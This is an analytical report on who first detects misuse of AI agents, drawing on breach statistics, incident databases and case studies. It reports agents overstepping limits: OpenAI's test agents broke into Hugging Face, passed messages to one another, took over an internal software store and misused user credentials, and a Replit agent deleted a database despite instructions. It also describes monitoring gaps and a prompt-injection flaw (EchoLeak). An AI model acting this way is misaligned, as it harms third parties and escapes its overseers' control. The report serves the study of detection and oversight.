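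The published median dwell time leaves out breaches that were never detected, and no one knows how many there are. The median would be nearly right if there were few of them, but if at least half of all intrusions were never detected, the true median would be longer than any dwell time on record.

Intrusions that people eventually detect can cause a similar error. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, but Mandiant found an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network. By the time someone notices, the records of how the intruder got in are gone, and investigators may have to count dwell time from the earliest surviving evidence.

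The problem is worse for new technology. If a company deployed an agent six months ago, nobody can yet have found misuse of it that lasted a year. The first cases counted will be those that someone noticed quickly, and those that took longer to notice will be added later, if at all. Early figures on how long misuse of agents goes unnoticed would therefore look reassuring even if operators were bad at noticing it.

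Mandiant's sample probably also lacks many of the fastest detections, because a company that stops an intruder within an hour has little need for outside investigators. Their absence would raise the median, so the median for all intrusions could be either higher or lower than 14 days. Still, leaving undetected intrusions out of any sample can only lower its median.

### Flaws that attackers used in secret

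In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before its public disclosure, to measure some of what had gone unnoticed. Their data, from the antivirus company Symantec, showed when harmless and malicious files had appeared on 11 million computers around the world.

The researchers started with flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and looked up when those files had first appeared on any of the computers. If a file appeared before the flaw was publicly disclosed, somebody had been using the flaw in secret. The method catches only attacks that leave a recognisable file on a monitored computer.

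Bilge and Dumitras found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. On average, attackers exploited the flaws for 312 days before disclosure. The number of attacks rose steeply afterward, by a factor of about 100,000 in the most extreme case.

The 312-day average measures how long attackers used a flaw against anyone. It is not a dwell time, because they may have reached a particular victim on the first day or the last. It also covers only 18 flaws, from a time when software and attackers were different.

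Google now publishes a related measure, the average time between the release of a patch for a flaw and the first exploitation. It was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security. A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released. Google's average includes flaws that attackers began to exploit only after the patch, which raise the average, while Bilge and Dumitras looked only at flaws that attackers had used beforehand. The two figures therefore don't show that the secret phase has shrunk from 312 days to 7.

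The rise after disclosure is more useful for understanding the Instagram case, because it makes it more plausible that takeovers surged late, after the instructions had spread on Telegram. Confirming that would still require Meta's daily counts.

### Breaches of AI systems

IBM has begun to count breaches that target AI itself. In its 2026 report, more than 20% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier (IBM, 2026). Of those organisations, 92% lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

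Most of these incidents seem to have come from weaknesses in the software around a model rather than from someone tricking the model. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or interfaces between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Meta's failure to compare email addresses was also a flaw in the software around the assistant.

Of the 600 organisations in IBM's 2025 report, 13% had an AI incident. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, played a part in 17% of those incidents, which comes to about 13 organisations. That is too few to say how long this kind of misuse usually lasts.

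The 2025 edition reports who discovered breaches involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. Security teams found 57% of them, outsiders found 31%, and attackers disclosed the remaining 12%. Identification took 185 days on average, about the same as for other breaches. IBM describes the 57% as a figure for AI security incidents, but the data cover only shadow AI. An employee who pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot creates a different problem from an outsider who misuses a company's own support agent. The 57% is therefore weak evidence that operators notice when someone misuses their agents.

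Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

### Do the figures fit the hypothesis?

The breach data count against the first part of the hypothesis, that prominent victims are the usual source of detection. Organisations find about half of their intrusions themselves. Neither Mandiant nor IBM counts famous victims separately, but a celebrity who complained to a company would normally be counted as an outside party. Even if every outside notice in Mandiant's data had come from a celebrity, celebrities would account for 34% of discoveries, against 52% for the organisations themselves. Most outside parties are not celebrities, and IBM's examples are security researchers, law enforcement and consultants.

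The 52% figure may be somewhat inaccurate. If an employee sees a defaced celebrity account online and calls the security team, the company might record this as an internal discovery, even though the attack on a famous victim prompted the call. This is unlikely to happen often in break-ins at ordinary firms, which seldom host celebrities' accounts, but it could easily happen at a social network.

The figures do not show whether ordinary victims were harmed earlier than famous ones, because they count the breached organisation as the victim and give one dwell time per incident. If a company lost the records of 50,000 customers over several weeks, for example, the statistics would not show whose records were taken first.

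The evidence is mixed on whether breaches go unnoticed for months, meaning at least 60 days. Mandiant's median is far shorter, at 14 days overall and 25 days for intrusions that others reported. Espionage and the North Korean workers went undetected for much longer than 60 days, at 122 days. IBM's median also exceeds 60 days if it is anywhere near the estimate above. The Instagram case took 44 days to detect, about three times as long as Mandiant's median intrusion but less than a quarter as long as IBM's average breach.

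A larger problem is that this research barely covers consumer account theft. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks on organisations, and people who lose an Instagram account don't hire it. The breaches in IBM's 2025 edition each involved thousands of records.

The organisation harmed by a corporate break-in usually also has the means to look for it. The criminal group UNC3944, for example, impersonates employees and asks company help desks to reset their passwords, a trick that closely resembles the one that worked on Meta's assistant. But the company deceived this way owns the account, keeps the logs and could lose its own data, so its security team has a strong reason to watch for the intruder.

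When someone steals an Instagram account, the account's owner suffers the loss, but Meta has the logs. The thief may never touch Meta's internal network, where its security team would look for an intruder. A company could therefore notice break-ins to its own systems in the 9 days Mandiant reports and still take months to notice that its support agent was giving away customers' accounts.

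## What do AI incident records show about who noticed first?

AI incident databases are public collections of reports, mostly news articles, about harm in which an AI system played a part. They cover people who lose an account or find their face in a fake picture, most of whom do not appear in statistics on corporate break-ins. But an entry exists only because somebody noticed the harm and told others about it, so the databases are a poor guide to harm that nobody notices.

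### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues call their six filters detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. To see how these work, suppose a company's AI support agent sends two password-reset links to thieves. One thief takes over a florist's account, and the other a footballer's account with five million followers.

An incident passes the detection filter if somebody could observe the harm, even if the operator never learns of the misuse. The florist and the footballer are both locked out of their accounts, so both cases usually pass. Attribution is harder, because someone has to recognise that an AI system failed. The florist assumes that a thief guessed the password, while the footballer's club hires a consultant, who asks how the password changed.

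Someone must then make a record that survives. The florist has a support ticket, which the company deletes after a year, while thousands of fans take screenshots of the footballer's page. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the footballer's followers include journalists. Next, the database has to pick up the report, which is more likely if the story runs in English in several outlets. Finally, the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident, and at this step the footballer no longer has an advantage over the florist.

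The pass rates below are invented to show how the filters combine.

| Filter | Florist | Footballer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 90% |
| Attribution | 20% | 60% |
| Recording | 50% | 90% |
| Disclosure | 5% | 80% |
| Capture | 20% | 70% |
| Scope | 90% | 90% |
| All six | 0.08% | 24% |

The bottom row is the product of the six rates above it. The footballer's case is about 300 times as likely as the florist's to enter the database, although the footballer's rate is at most 16 times the florist's at any single filter. Mengesha and colleagues write more generally that the biases multiply from stage to stage.

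Suppose there are 10,000 separate thefts, and 10 of the victims are prominent, like the footballer. At these rates the database would gain about eight entries about ordinary victims and two about prominent ones. Prominent people would make up 0.1% of the victims but 23% of the entries.

An AI incident database records a mass attack as a single entry. If a footballer and a florist lost their accounts through the same flaw, the footballer's publicity could bring the florist's case into the database too. The entry would probably lead with the footballer, even if the florist lost an account weeks earlier.

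Incident databases can miss most cases of a harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 AI chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations with US users. One of the main databases had 12 matching entries for that year. A few of those covered many conversations each, but together the 12 covered at most about 110,000, or less than 3% of the estimate. The estimate extends figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots and could be well off, but it would have to be more than 18 times too high for the database to have caught most of these conversations.

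### How the two main databases find their entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions, and that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them, or about 40 each. Most contributors send in articles about incidents that they happen to read, though some search for cases or set up keyword alerts. Human editors decide what qualifies, and had accepted 1,460 incidents by the time of the count.

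The number of articles attached to an incident is not a reliable measure of how much attention it received, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The paper covers 962 incidents in the AIID, which had between 1 and 58 reports each, and finds that a single prolific contributor often supplied most of the reports for an incident. One contributor said they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out.

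The other large collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor is largely automated. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards that could lead to incidents, and unrelated material. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it.

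The monitor is much bigger than the AIID partly because it counts some events more than once. The software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat later coverage of the same event as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

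The four-day window makes early ordinary victims harder to find. If a local paper reports a florist's stolen account in March and the national press reports a footballer's in May, the two articles could become unrelated entries, and a researcher who opened the May entry would find no mention of the florist.

### Why counting the entries would mislead

Famous victims could reveal most of the recorded misuse of AI agents even if operators caught most misuse themselves. Suppose operators' monitoring reveals 900 of 1,000 incidents and famous victims reveal the other 100. If 1% of the first group and half of the second reach the news, a database built from news reports will contain 9 incidents that operators caught and 50 that famous victims revealed. Famous victims would then have revealed 85% of the incidents in the database but only 10% of all incidents.

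An incident database could instead exaggerate how often developers and operators notice misuse first if it includes many company announcements. Companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to publicise misuse that their own staff caught, since it makes their monitoring look good. They have less reason to announce cases that a customer noticed first.

News reports also tend to describe how an incident became public rather than how it was first noticed. A journalist can usually establish when a victim complained in public, but not what an analyst at the company saw the week before. Databases that draw on these reports lack the same information, and companies seldom supply it. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tried to collect official responses from developers and operators. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had any official response, and that 97% of the reports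 tagged as responses did not meet the database's own definition. Many were quotes that journalists had obtained, or reactions from victims and legislators.

### What researchers have coded so far

Researchers have sorted AI incidents by harm, cause and victim, but the main coding studies do not record who first noticed them. Richards and colleagues come closest to recording whether the victims were prominent. They tagged every incident with the groups it harmed, and one of their eight groups is called "prominent".

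However, their tag applies to people harmed *because* they are well known, as when a scammer copies an actor's face. A footballer who loses an account to a thief choosing targets at random would not clearly qualify, even if the footballer's complaint exposed the whole scheme. The most common groups in their data were the public (39% of incidents), users (35%) and vulnerable individuals (34%), all ahead of prominent people, with some incidents counted in several groups. It is therefore hard to claim that the AIID mostly records harm to celebrities, but these figures don't show whose complaints led to discovery.

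Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, had two people code 499 incidents by the kind of output, who was harmed, what the harm was and what went wrong. Most incidents harmed people other than the system's user, so an operator that listens only to its own users may never hear from the people its system harms.

When a report left the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible case. That may be reasonable for a study of risks, but it would make a study of detection unreliable. A coder who doesn't know who noticed first has to write "unknown", because a guess would probably favour whoever appears in the headline.

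In a larger study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. They recorded harms and causes but likewise left out who or what discovered each incident. They also note that the monitor gives a full date for each incident, while the AIID gives only the year. To calculate a gap of 44 days for an AIID incident, a researcher would have to go back to the original articles.

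Future reports may also leave out who noticed first. Pustozerova and colleagues propose 17 elements that a report on a compromised agent should contain, including the agent's messages, its tools and the chain of people or agents that gave it the task, but none of them is who noticed the problem. They mention VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing security incidents, as a model for reports that protect privacy by using fixed categories. AI incident databases could borrow the VERIS category for how an organisation discovered an incident.

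### Eight cases and the rules for coding them

Without such data, the best available evidence is a set of cases with fairly well-known histories. The table below covers seven incidents and one vulnerability. For comparison, two of the incidents involve image generators rather than agents.

An incident starts on the first known date when someone's property, account or likeness was used without permission. Detection means the same as before, and a victim's prominence is again judged as it was before the incident. An unnamed individual account holder counts as ordinary.

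The last column is "yes" if the same flaw, tool or group of agents harmed an ordinary victim at least a day before the first prominent one. If there was no prominent victim, the harm must have come at least a day before detection. The entry is "unknown" if public records don't mention earlier ordinary victims, because such victims would also be missing from the records if nobody had noticed them.

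| Case | Start | Detection | Gap | Detection source | Prominent victim | Earlier ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | 17 April 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 44 days | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents misuse Hugging Face accounts | 13 May 2026 | Between 20 July and 26 August 2026 | 68–105 days | Operator, in a later review | No | Yes |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | 11–13 July 2026 | 2–4 days | Target | Yes | Yes |
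| Espionage using Claude Code | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown | Developer, also the operator | Yes | Unknown |
| EchoLeak | No known misuse | Does not apply | Does not apply | Outside researchers found the flaw | No | No |
| Replit database deletion | July 2025 | Same day | Under a day | Victim | Yes | Unknown |
| Fake nude images at a New Jersey school | Summer 2023 | October 2023 | About 1–4 months | People at the school | No | Yes |
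| Fake images of Taylor Swift | January 2024 | January 2024 | About a day on X | Other users and the press | Yes | Unknown |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case after Instagram began inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the model mainly responsible as a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so this was not a deployed agent in the ordinary sense. The case still shows how well a target and an operator can detect an agent's unauthorised actions.

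Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security data, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. They could tell that an autonomous system was attacking them, but not whose it was or which model powered it.

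The exact date of detection is unclear. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack ended on Monday 13 July, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July.

Both accounts could be right if software flagged the intrusion at the weekend and a person recognised it on Monday. One of the company's fixes supports this explanation, because serious alerts now reach a member of staff within minutes on "any day of the week".

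OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its post on 16 July, according to two people cited in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, a Reuters article reprinted by Aaj TV. By then, at least a week had passed since the model first behaved worryingly. One source also said that monitoring systems had sometimes been disconnected in earlier tests, though Reuters couldn't establish whether this had anything to do with the break-in.

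Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which also draws on Reuters, offers a partial explanation for the delay. OpenAI often runs many tests at once, and four people said this can make it hard for employees to monitor everything.

OpenAI did have warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several points at which its staff or software noticed something wrong:

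| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no wider response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of an internal software store | Staff found that agents had taken control of the store, took it offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
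| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving access rights | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection |

OpenAI's monitoring picked up the agents' activity on 27 June, one day after that round of it began. Staff who could have stopped the test knew what the agents were doing and judged it safe to continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI now accepts that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A study that recorded only the date of the first alert, or only the date of the public announcement, would miss this kind of failure.

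Between the break-in and its discovery, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July. Fox Business, citing four people including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the companies first communicated on 20 July. Wolf may not have counted, or known about, a routine customer enquiry.

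On 20 July the companies compared records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. During its own investigation, it had also seen the address of an OpenAI server and an account on another service that the agents had used to store files. Neither company could see the whole attack from its own logs.

This case is hard to classify. Hugging Face is well known, so it counts as a prominent victim, but it caught the intruders with its own software and would have done so even if it were obscure. OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July with its own alert, which it did not connect to the break-in that day. Hugging Face's public post may have helped OpenAI make the connection the next day, but finding the stolen credentials would probably have led to the same phone call.

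Ordinary victims were affected before Hugging Face itself, but only by a day or two. The agents were using an account on the other service by 9 July, and on 10 July they collected the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, who had already exposed them by accident. The break-in to Hugging Face's own systems started on 11 July.

On 29 July, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the public still didn't know exactly when OpenAI had realised it was responsible. A coder working then would have had to rely on Reuters' anonymous sources. OpenAI's later report gave a precise date, which largely confirmed the sources' account. An incident's entry can therefore change from "unknown" to a specific date within a few weeks if the operator publishes enough.

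### The accounts nobody was looking for

The agents had also misused Hugging Face accounts two months before the break-in. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had compromised two user accounts on 13 May, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). The agents had used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for ways in.

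OpenAI had disclosed part of this in its August report, where it wrote that an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential on 13 May to look for a biology file. The company told Reuters that it had already disclosed the event, but the researchers replied that the probing went further than the report described. By OpenAI's account, the misuse was discovered within 105 days, and the additional probing became known after about 120 days.

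Of the cases in the table, this one comes closest to ordinary victims going unnoticed for months. The account holders remain unnamed, and there is no sign that any of them complained or even knew. The search that followed the July break-in at a well-known company exposed the misuse. The break-in prompted OpenAI to go back through its records and gave outside researchers a reason to look for more traces of its agents.

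Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the May probing was part of the July attack, and the two may have been largely unrelated. Wiedermann-Moeller still argues that catching the probing in May could have prevented the larger incident. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, calls the probing a "clear warning sign".

Researchers have since linked OpenAI's agents to incidents at a dormant German wiki and at RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its AI was behind the RubyGems activity only after the Nightingale Collective found it. The table omits these cases because their dates are too uncertain. The cases suggest that misuse can come to light without a famous victim, since a small research group and an individual with no official role uncovered it. The dormant wiki was far from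 prominent and may have had nobody left to notice an intruder.

### Cases that developers and researchers found

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. The company attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. In a public report that November, it said the group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic develops and operates the tool, so its staff could see the attackers' requests directly. None of the targets appears to have alerted the company.

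This case counts against the claim about famous victims, because the developer, Anthropic, noticed the misuse even though several of the targets would count as prominent. The case doesn't show how fast the monitoring was, because Anthropic dated its own discovery but not the start of the campaign. It also can't show how often similar campaigns escape notice, because the public knows about it from a company describing its own success.

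EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant might then leak the recipient's data without the recipient clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and told Microsoft, which fixed it before they published their findings in June 2025. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

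Pustozerova and colleagues list EchoLeak as a vulnerability, and it belongs in the table only as a contrast. If no attacker used the flaw, there was no misuse to detect and no victim to overlook. Counting it as an incident would overstate how well researchers detect misuse.

### Jason Lemkin's missing database

The clearest example of a prominent victim noticing first involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database despite instructions to change nothing. Lemkin discovered the loss the same day and posted about it on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and promised new safeguards.

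Lemkin's audience probably explains why the press covered the deletion and perhaps why the chief executive replied. But anyone whose database vanishes during a working session is likely to notice just as quickly, however few followers they have.

That customer's report might have ended up in a support queue, and nobody outside Replit knows whether earlier reports did. The case therefore only weakly supports the claim about famous victims. It shows a well-known person making a failure public, but there is no evidence that the same failure had already harmed less well-known users.

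### Taylor Swift and the schools

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The Verge reported that one post stayed up for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account. Fans reported the posts in large numbers, and politicians called for new laws. People often remember this as the moment when the problem became visible, although it wasn't a failure of an agent, since image generators only produce content.

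Ordinary victims had come forward months earlier. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates and shared them in messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues point out that the girls had never used the app. They had no account with its operator and no obvious way to complain to it.

A high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned of a similar case in October 2023. Richards and colleagues report that students had made or shared the images during the summer. Parents wrote to other parents, organised meetings and demanded action from the school. The police investigated but never recovered any images. Newspapers in the United Kingdom covered the story after the local council acknowledged it. The AIID's editors tagged 21 reports as responses to this case, one of the highest totals in the database.

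The school cases fit the claim that ordinary people suffer first, but not the claim that they go unseen until a celebrity is involved. Parents and students in two towns had prompted police investigations and international coverage before the Swift images appeared. In Westfield, the school learned about the images months after they were made, but no famous person brought them to its attention.

Different tools may also have harmed the two groups. The Spanish students used a "nudification" app, while 404 Media linked the Swift images to a Telegram group whose members used other software, including a Microsoft image generator. If all fake sexual images count as a single incident, ordinary victims came months earlier. The table treats each tool separately, so its entry is "unknown".

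### What the table suggests

Seven of the eight cases involved actual harm, and five of those had a prominent victim. The Replit case is the only one where the prominent victim was clearly the first to notice. Hugging Face is a second if a well-known company catching an intruder with its own software counts as a prominent victim raising the alarm. A looser count could also include the Instagram and Swift cases, since visible harm to famous people may have prompted the response.

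The total is therefore between one and four of the seven events (14% to 57%), depending entirely on how a coder classifies three difficult ones.

Detection times show a more consistent pattern. The longest known delays were at Hugging Face in May, at the New Jersey school and on Instagram, and all three involved ordinary victims. When a company was monitoring its own systems or a user was watching the screen, detection took hours or days. Statistics on corporate break-ins similarly show that organisations that look for intruders find them fairly quickly. This suggests that a victim's fame may matter less than whether someone is watching the place where the harm occurs.

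These cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't yield a percentage for AI agents in general. They were included because they are well documented, and some also because they illustrate different detection sources. The claim would have held for a list of seven celebrity scandals but not for one taken from developers' own threat reports.

Even if these seven cases were a random sample, they would be too few to estimate how often prominent victims discover misuse. A prominent victim discovered it in one of the seven, so the usual 95% confidence interval for that share runs from less than 1% to about 58%.

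### A study that could answer the question

A proper test would start with a random sample of incidents in which an AI agent caused harm. To build it, researchers could combine the AIID and the OECD monitor, remove duplicates, exclude vulnerabilities that had not caused harm, and check that each system acted through tools. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find matching incidents in the AIID, and they recommend that people inspect the results. The same method could be used for the first round of screening.

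Estimating a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 384 incidents, by the standard formula (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05²). There may not be that many well-documented agent incidents yet. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the academic literature on attacks on AI is large, but that relatively few cases have been documented in real use. If only 100 incidents qualify, researchers should code all of them and report how much remains uncertain.

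Two people would then code each incident independently, recording the dates of first harm, detection and surfacing, and the detection source, which may be "unknown". They should judge each victim's prominence before reading how the incident came to light, because knowing that a complaint succeeded may lead them to rate the victim as prominent.

Researchers can check how well the coders agree with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares their disagreements with those expected by chance. If two coders disagree on 20% of incidents when chance alone would produce 60%, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.60, or 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The conventional threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80.

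Jiao and colleagues had two team members code each incident and measured their agreement on a random subset of 150. Agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for its cause, so they treated their findings about causes as provisional. Detection source might be even harder to code consistently, as the difficulty over Hugging Face suggests. Coders would need written rules for such cases before they start, and a trial round to find where the rules fail. Li and colleagues trained their coders this way on a random 10% of their incidents.

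The result could depend on how researchers count incidents when they don't know who revealed them. Suppose that prominent victims revealed 60 of 400 incidents, someone else revealed 140, and the source of the other 200 is unknown. If the researchers drop the unknown cases, they will report that prominent victims revealed 30%. But the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 15%, if prominent victims revealed none of the unknown cases, to 65%, if they revealed all of them. Researchers would need to publish that range to report the result honestly.

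Even if researchers coded every incident in the databases perfectly, their results would cover only the incidents that got there. They therefore need a second sample that doesn't depend on the news, such as operators' internal records or legally required notices, coded under the same rules. If prominent victims revealed 40% of the incidents in the news sample but 5% of those in the operators' records, most of the apparent pattern would come from how incidents are selected for the news and the databases. Similar percentages in both samples would make the claim about prominent victims much harder to dismiss.

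Two samples could also help estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Epidemiologists do this with overlapping lists of patients. If one list has 200 cases, another has 300 and 100 appear on both, the estimated total is 200 × 300 / 100, or 600. The two lists together contain 400 different cases, so an estimated 200 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for the AIID and the OECD monitor because they draw on much of the same news, so comparing them would underestimate the number of missing incidents. Comparing a news database with operators' records would be better, but it would still miss any incident that neither the press nor the operator noticed.

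## Why would a famous victim be noticed when thousands of others are not?

An operator's logs record the theft of a famous person's account the same way they record any other. If famous victims do bring misuse to light, the reason must lie outside the logs. Five mechanisms are plausible: an audience sees the harm, the victim can reach the operator's staff, somebody works out the cause, journalists and security firms take an interest, or the attacker wants attention. Some of these depend less on fame than on things that often come with it, such as money and useful contacts.

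### Harm that an audience can see

Nobody had posted on the Obama White House's Instagram account since January 2017, so its owners had little reason to log in and find that they were locked out. International Business Times UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026) reports that the hacked account briefly displayed an AI-generated image with a caption claiming that the White House was under Shiite control. Any follower could see that something was wrong. If a thief had quietly taken a dormant account to resell its username, the owner might not have found out for months.

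A large audience makes an alert likely even if very few viewers would raise one. Suppose one viewer in 100,000 knows a journalist or an employee of the operator and contacts them. If *n* people see the page, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, which is 0.2% for 200 viewers and more than 99.99% for a million. The rate is invented, but the two chances would still be far apart at any similarly low rate.

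However, a defaced page doesn't show how somebody took over the account. Thieves had other ways to steal Instagram accounts, so staff could have restored the page and blamed a stolen password. Visible harm therefore better explains why the public learns of a theft than why an operator finds the flaw that allowed it.

### Ways to reach Meta's staff

Ordinary users who lost their accounts had to ask for help from the same automated support system that was giving accounts away. Meta has long treated some users differently. In December 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published an opinion on one programme that does this, called cross-check.

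Meta told the Oversight Board that it tried to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. Even with 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day. Cross-check protects selected users from these mistakes. When Meta first judges that a post breaks the rules, it removes the post immediately if it came from an ordinary user, but leaves a listed user's post up until a person has reviewed it. The board found that ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach reviewers who could apply all of Meta's rules and exceptions.

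Meta chose the users listed in its cross-check programme largely for business reasons. It had clear criteria for including business partners and government leaders, but it was less clear how journalists and civil society groups could be included. The whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed that the programme covered millions of accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Meta kept the programme after the board criticised it, and in April 2024 renamed the part based on lists of users.

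The opinion is only indirect evidence about stolen accounts, because cross-check deals with the removal of posts. It shows that Meta rationed human attention and gave more of it to important users. Even so, decisions on those users' posts took more than five days on average.

Meta's internal Online Operations system, or "Oops", is closer to the Instagram case. SiliconANGLE (2022), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees could use it to flag friends, relatives, business partners or public figures who had lost access to their accounts. The system handled 22,000 tasks in 2017 and 50,270 in 2020, according to Neowin's *Meta cracks down on rogue employees exploiting "Oops" and taking bribes*.

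A large following didn't guarantee this kind of help. TechSpot mentions a model with 650,000 Instagram followers who paid a middleman $7,000 to get the account back. Access depends more on contacts than on fame, so someone with few followers who knew a Meta employee might have done better.

A victim with access to a channel like Oops can also get an account back without anyone discovering the flaw. The 2020 total averages about 137 tasks a day. If ten famous victims had used a channel that busy during the 44 days of the takeovers, they would have added ten requests to about 6,000. Those ten would have looked routine unless somebody asked how the thieves had got in. It is unclear whether Oops still existed in 2026.

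### Working out the cause

A victim who blames a weak password or a phishing message will probably change the password and do nothing more. In a comment under the June 2026 article by Krebs on Security, a reader called Sasha said they had received several emails from Instagram the week before, apologising for login trouble. Sasha concluded that someone was trying to reset the password, turned on an extra login check and wrote, "Every week, it's something different".

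If the faulty tool sent those emails, Sasha, an ordinary user, saw a sign of the misuse at about the time Meta discovered it, or a few days earlier, and sensibly treated it as a nuisance. But the emails may have come from an unrelated attempt to get into the account; Sasha could not tell which, and readers of the comment cannot either.

Famous people don't generally know more than others about how account recovery works, though they can hire a consultant. The victims who quickly described what was happening to their accounts tended to be experts, such as the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong. Expertise may therefore explain some discoveries that look like the effect of fame. No study seems to have compared how often famous and ordinary victims identify the cause correctly.

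### What journalists and security firms choose to report

In a 1965 study of foreign news in Norwegian newspapers, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed twelve factors that affect whether an event becomes news. One was the involvement of elite people. By that reasoning, the hacking of a president's office is more likely to be reported than the hacking of a florist's shop.

Coverage of hacking is uneven. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* contrasts two operations reported by the security company Kaspersky Lab. The Mask, which had been spying on government agencies and energy companies since at least 2007, got little coverage even though Kaspersky called it the most advanced campaign of its kind. Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted computer systems at the 2018 Olympics, led to more than 2,000 news stories. The Olympics are famous, but the disruption was also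 much easier to see than spying, so the comparison can't show whether fame or visibility attracted reporters.

Security firms choose which attacks to publicise. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, such as activists, charities and journalists. Of those 82, 22 (4% of all commercial reports) focused mainly on these threats, 30 gave them limited analysis and 30 mentioned them only in passing.

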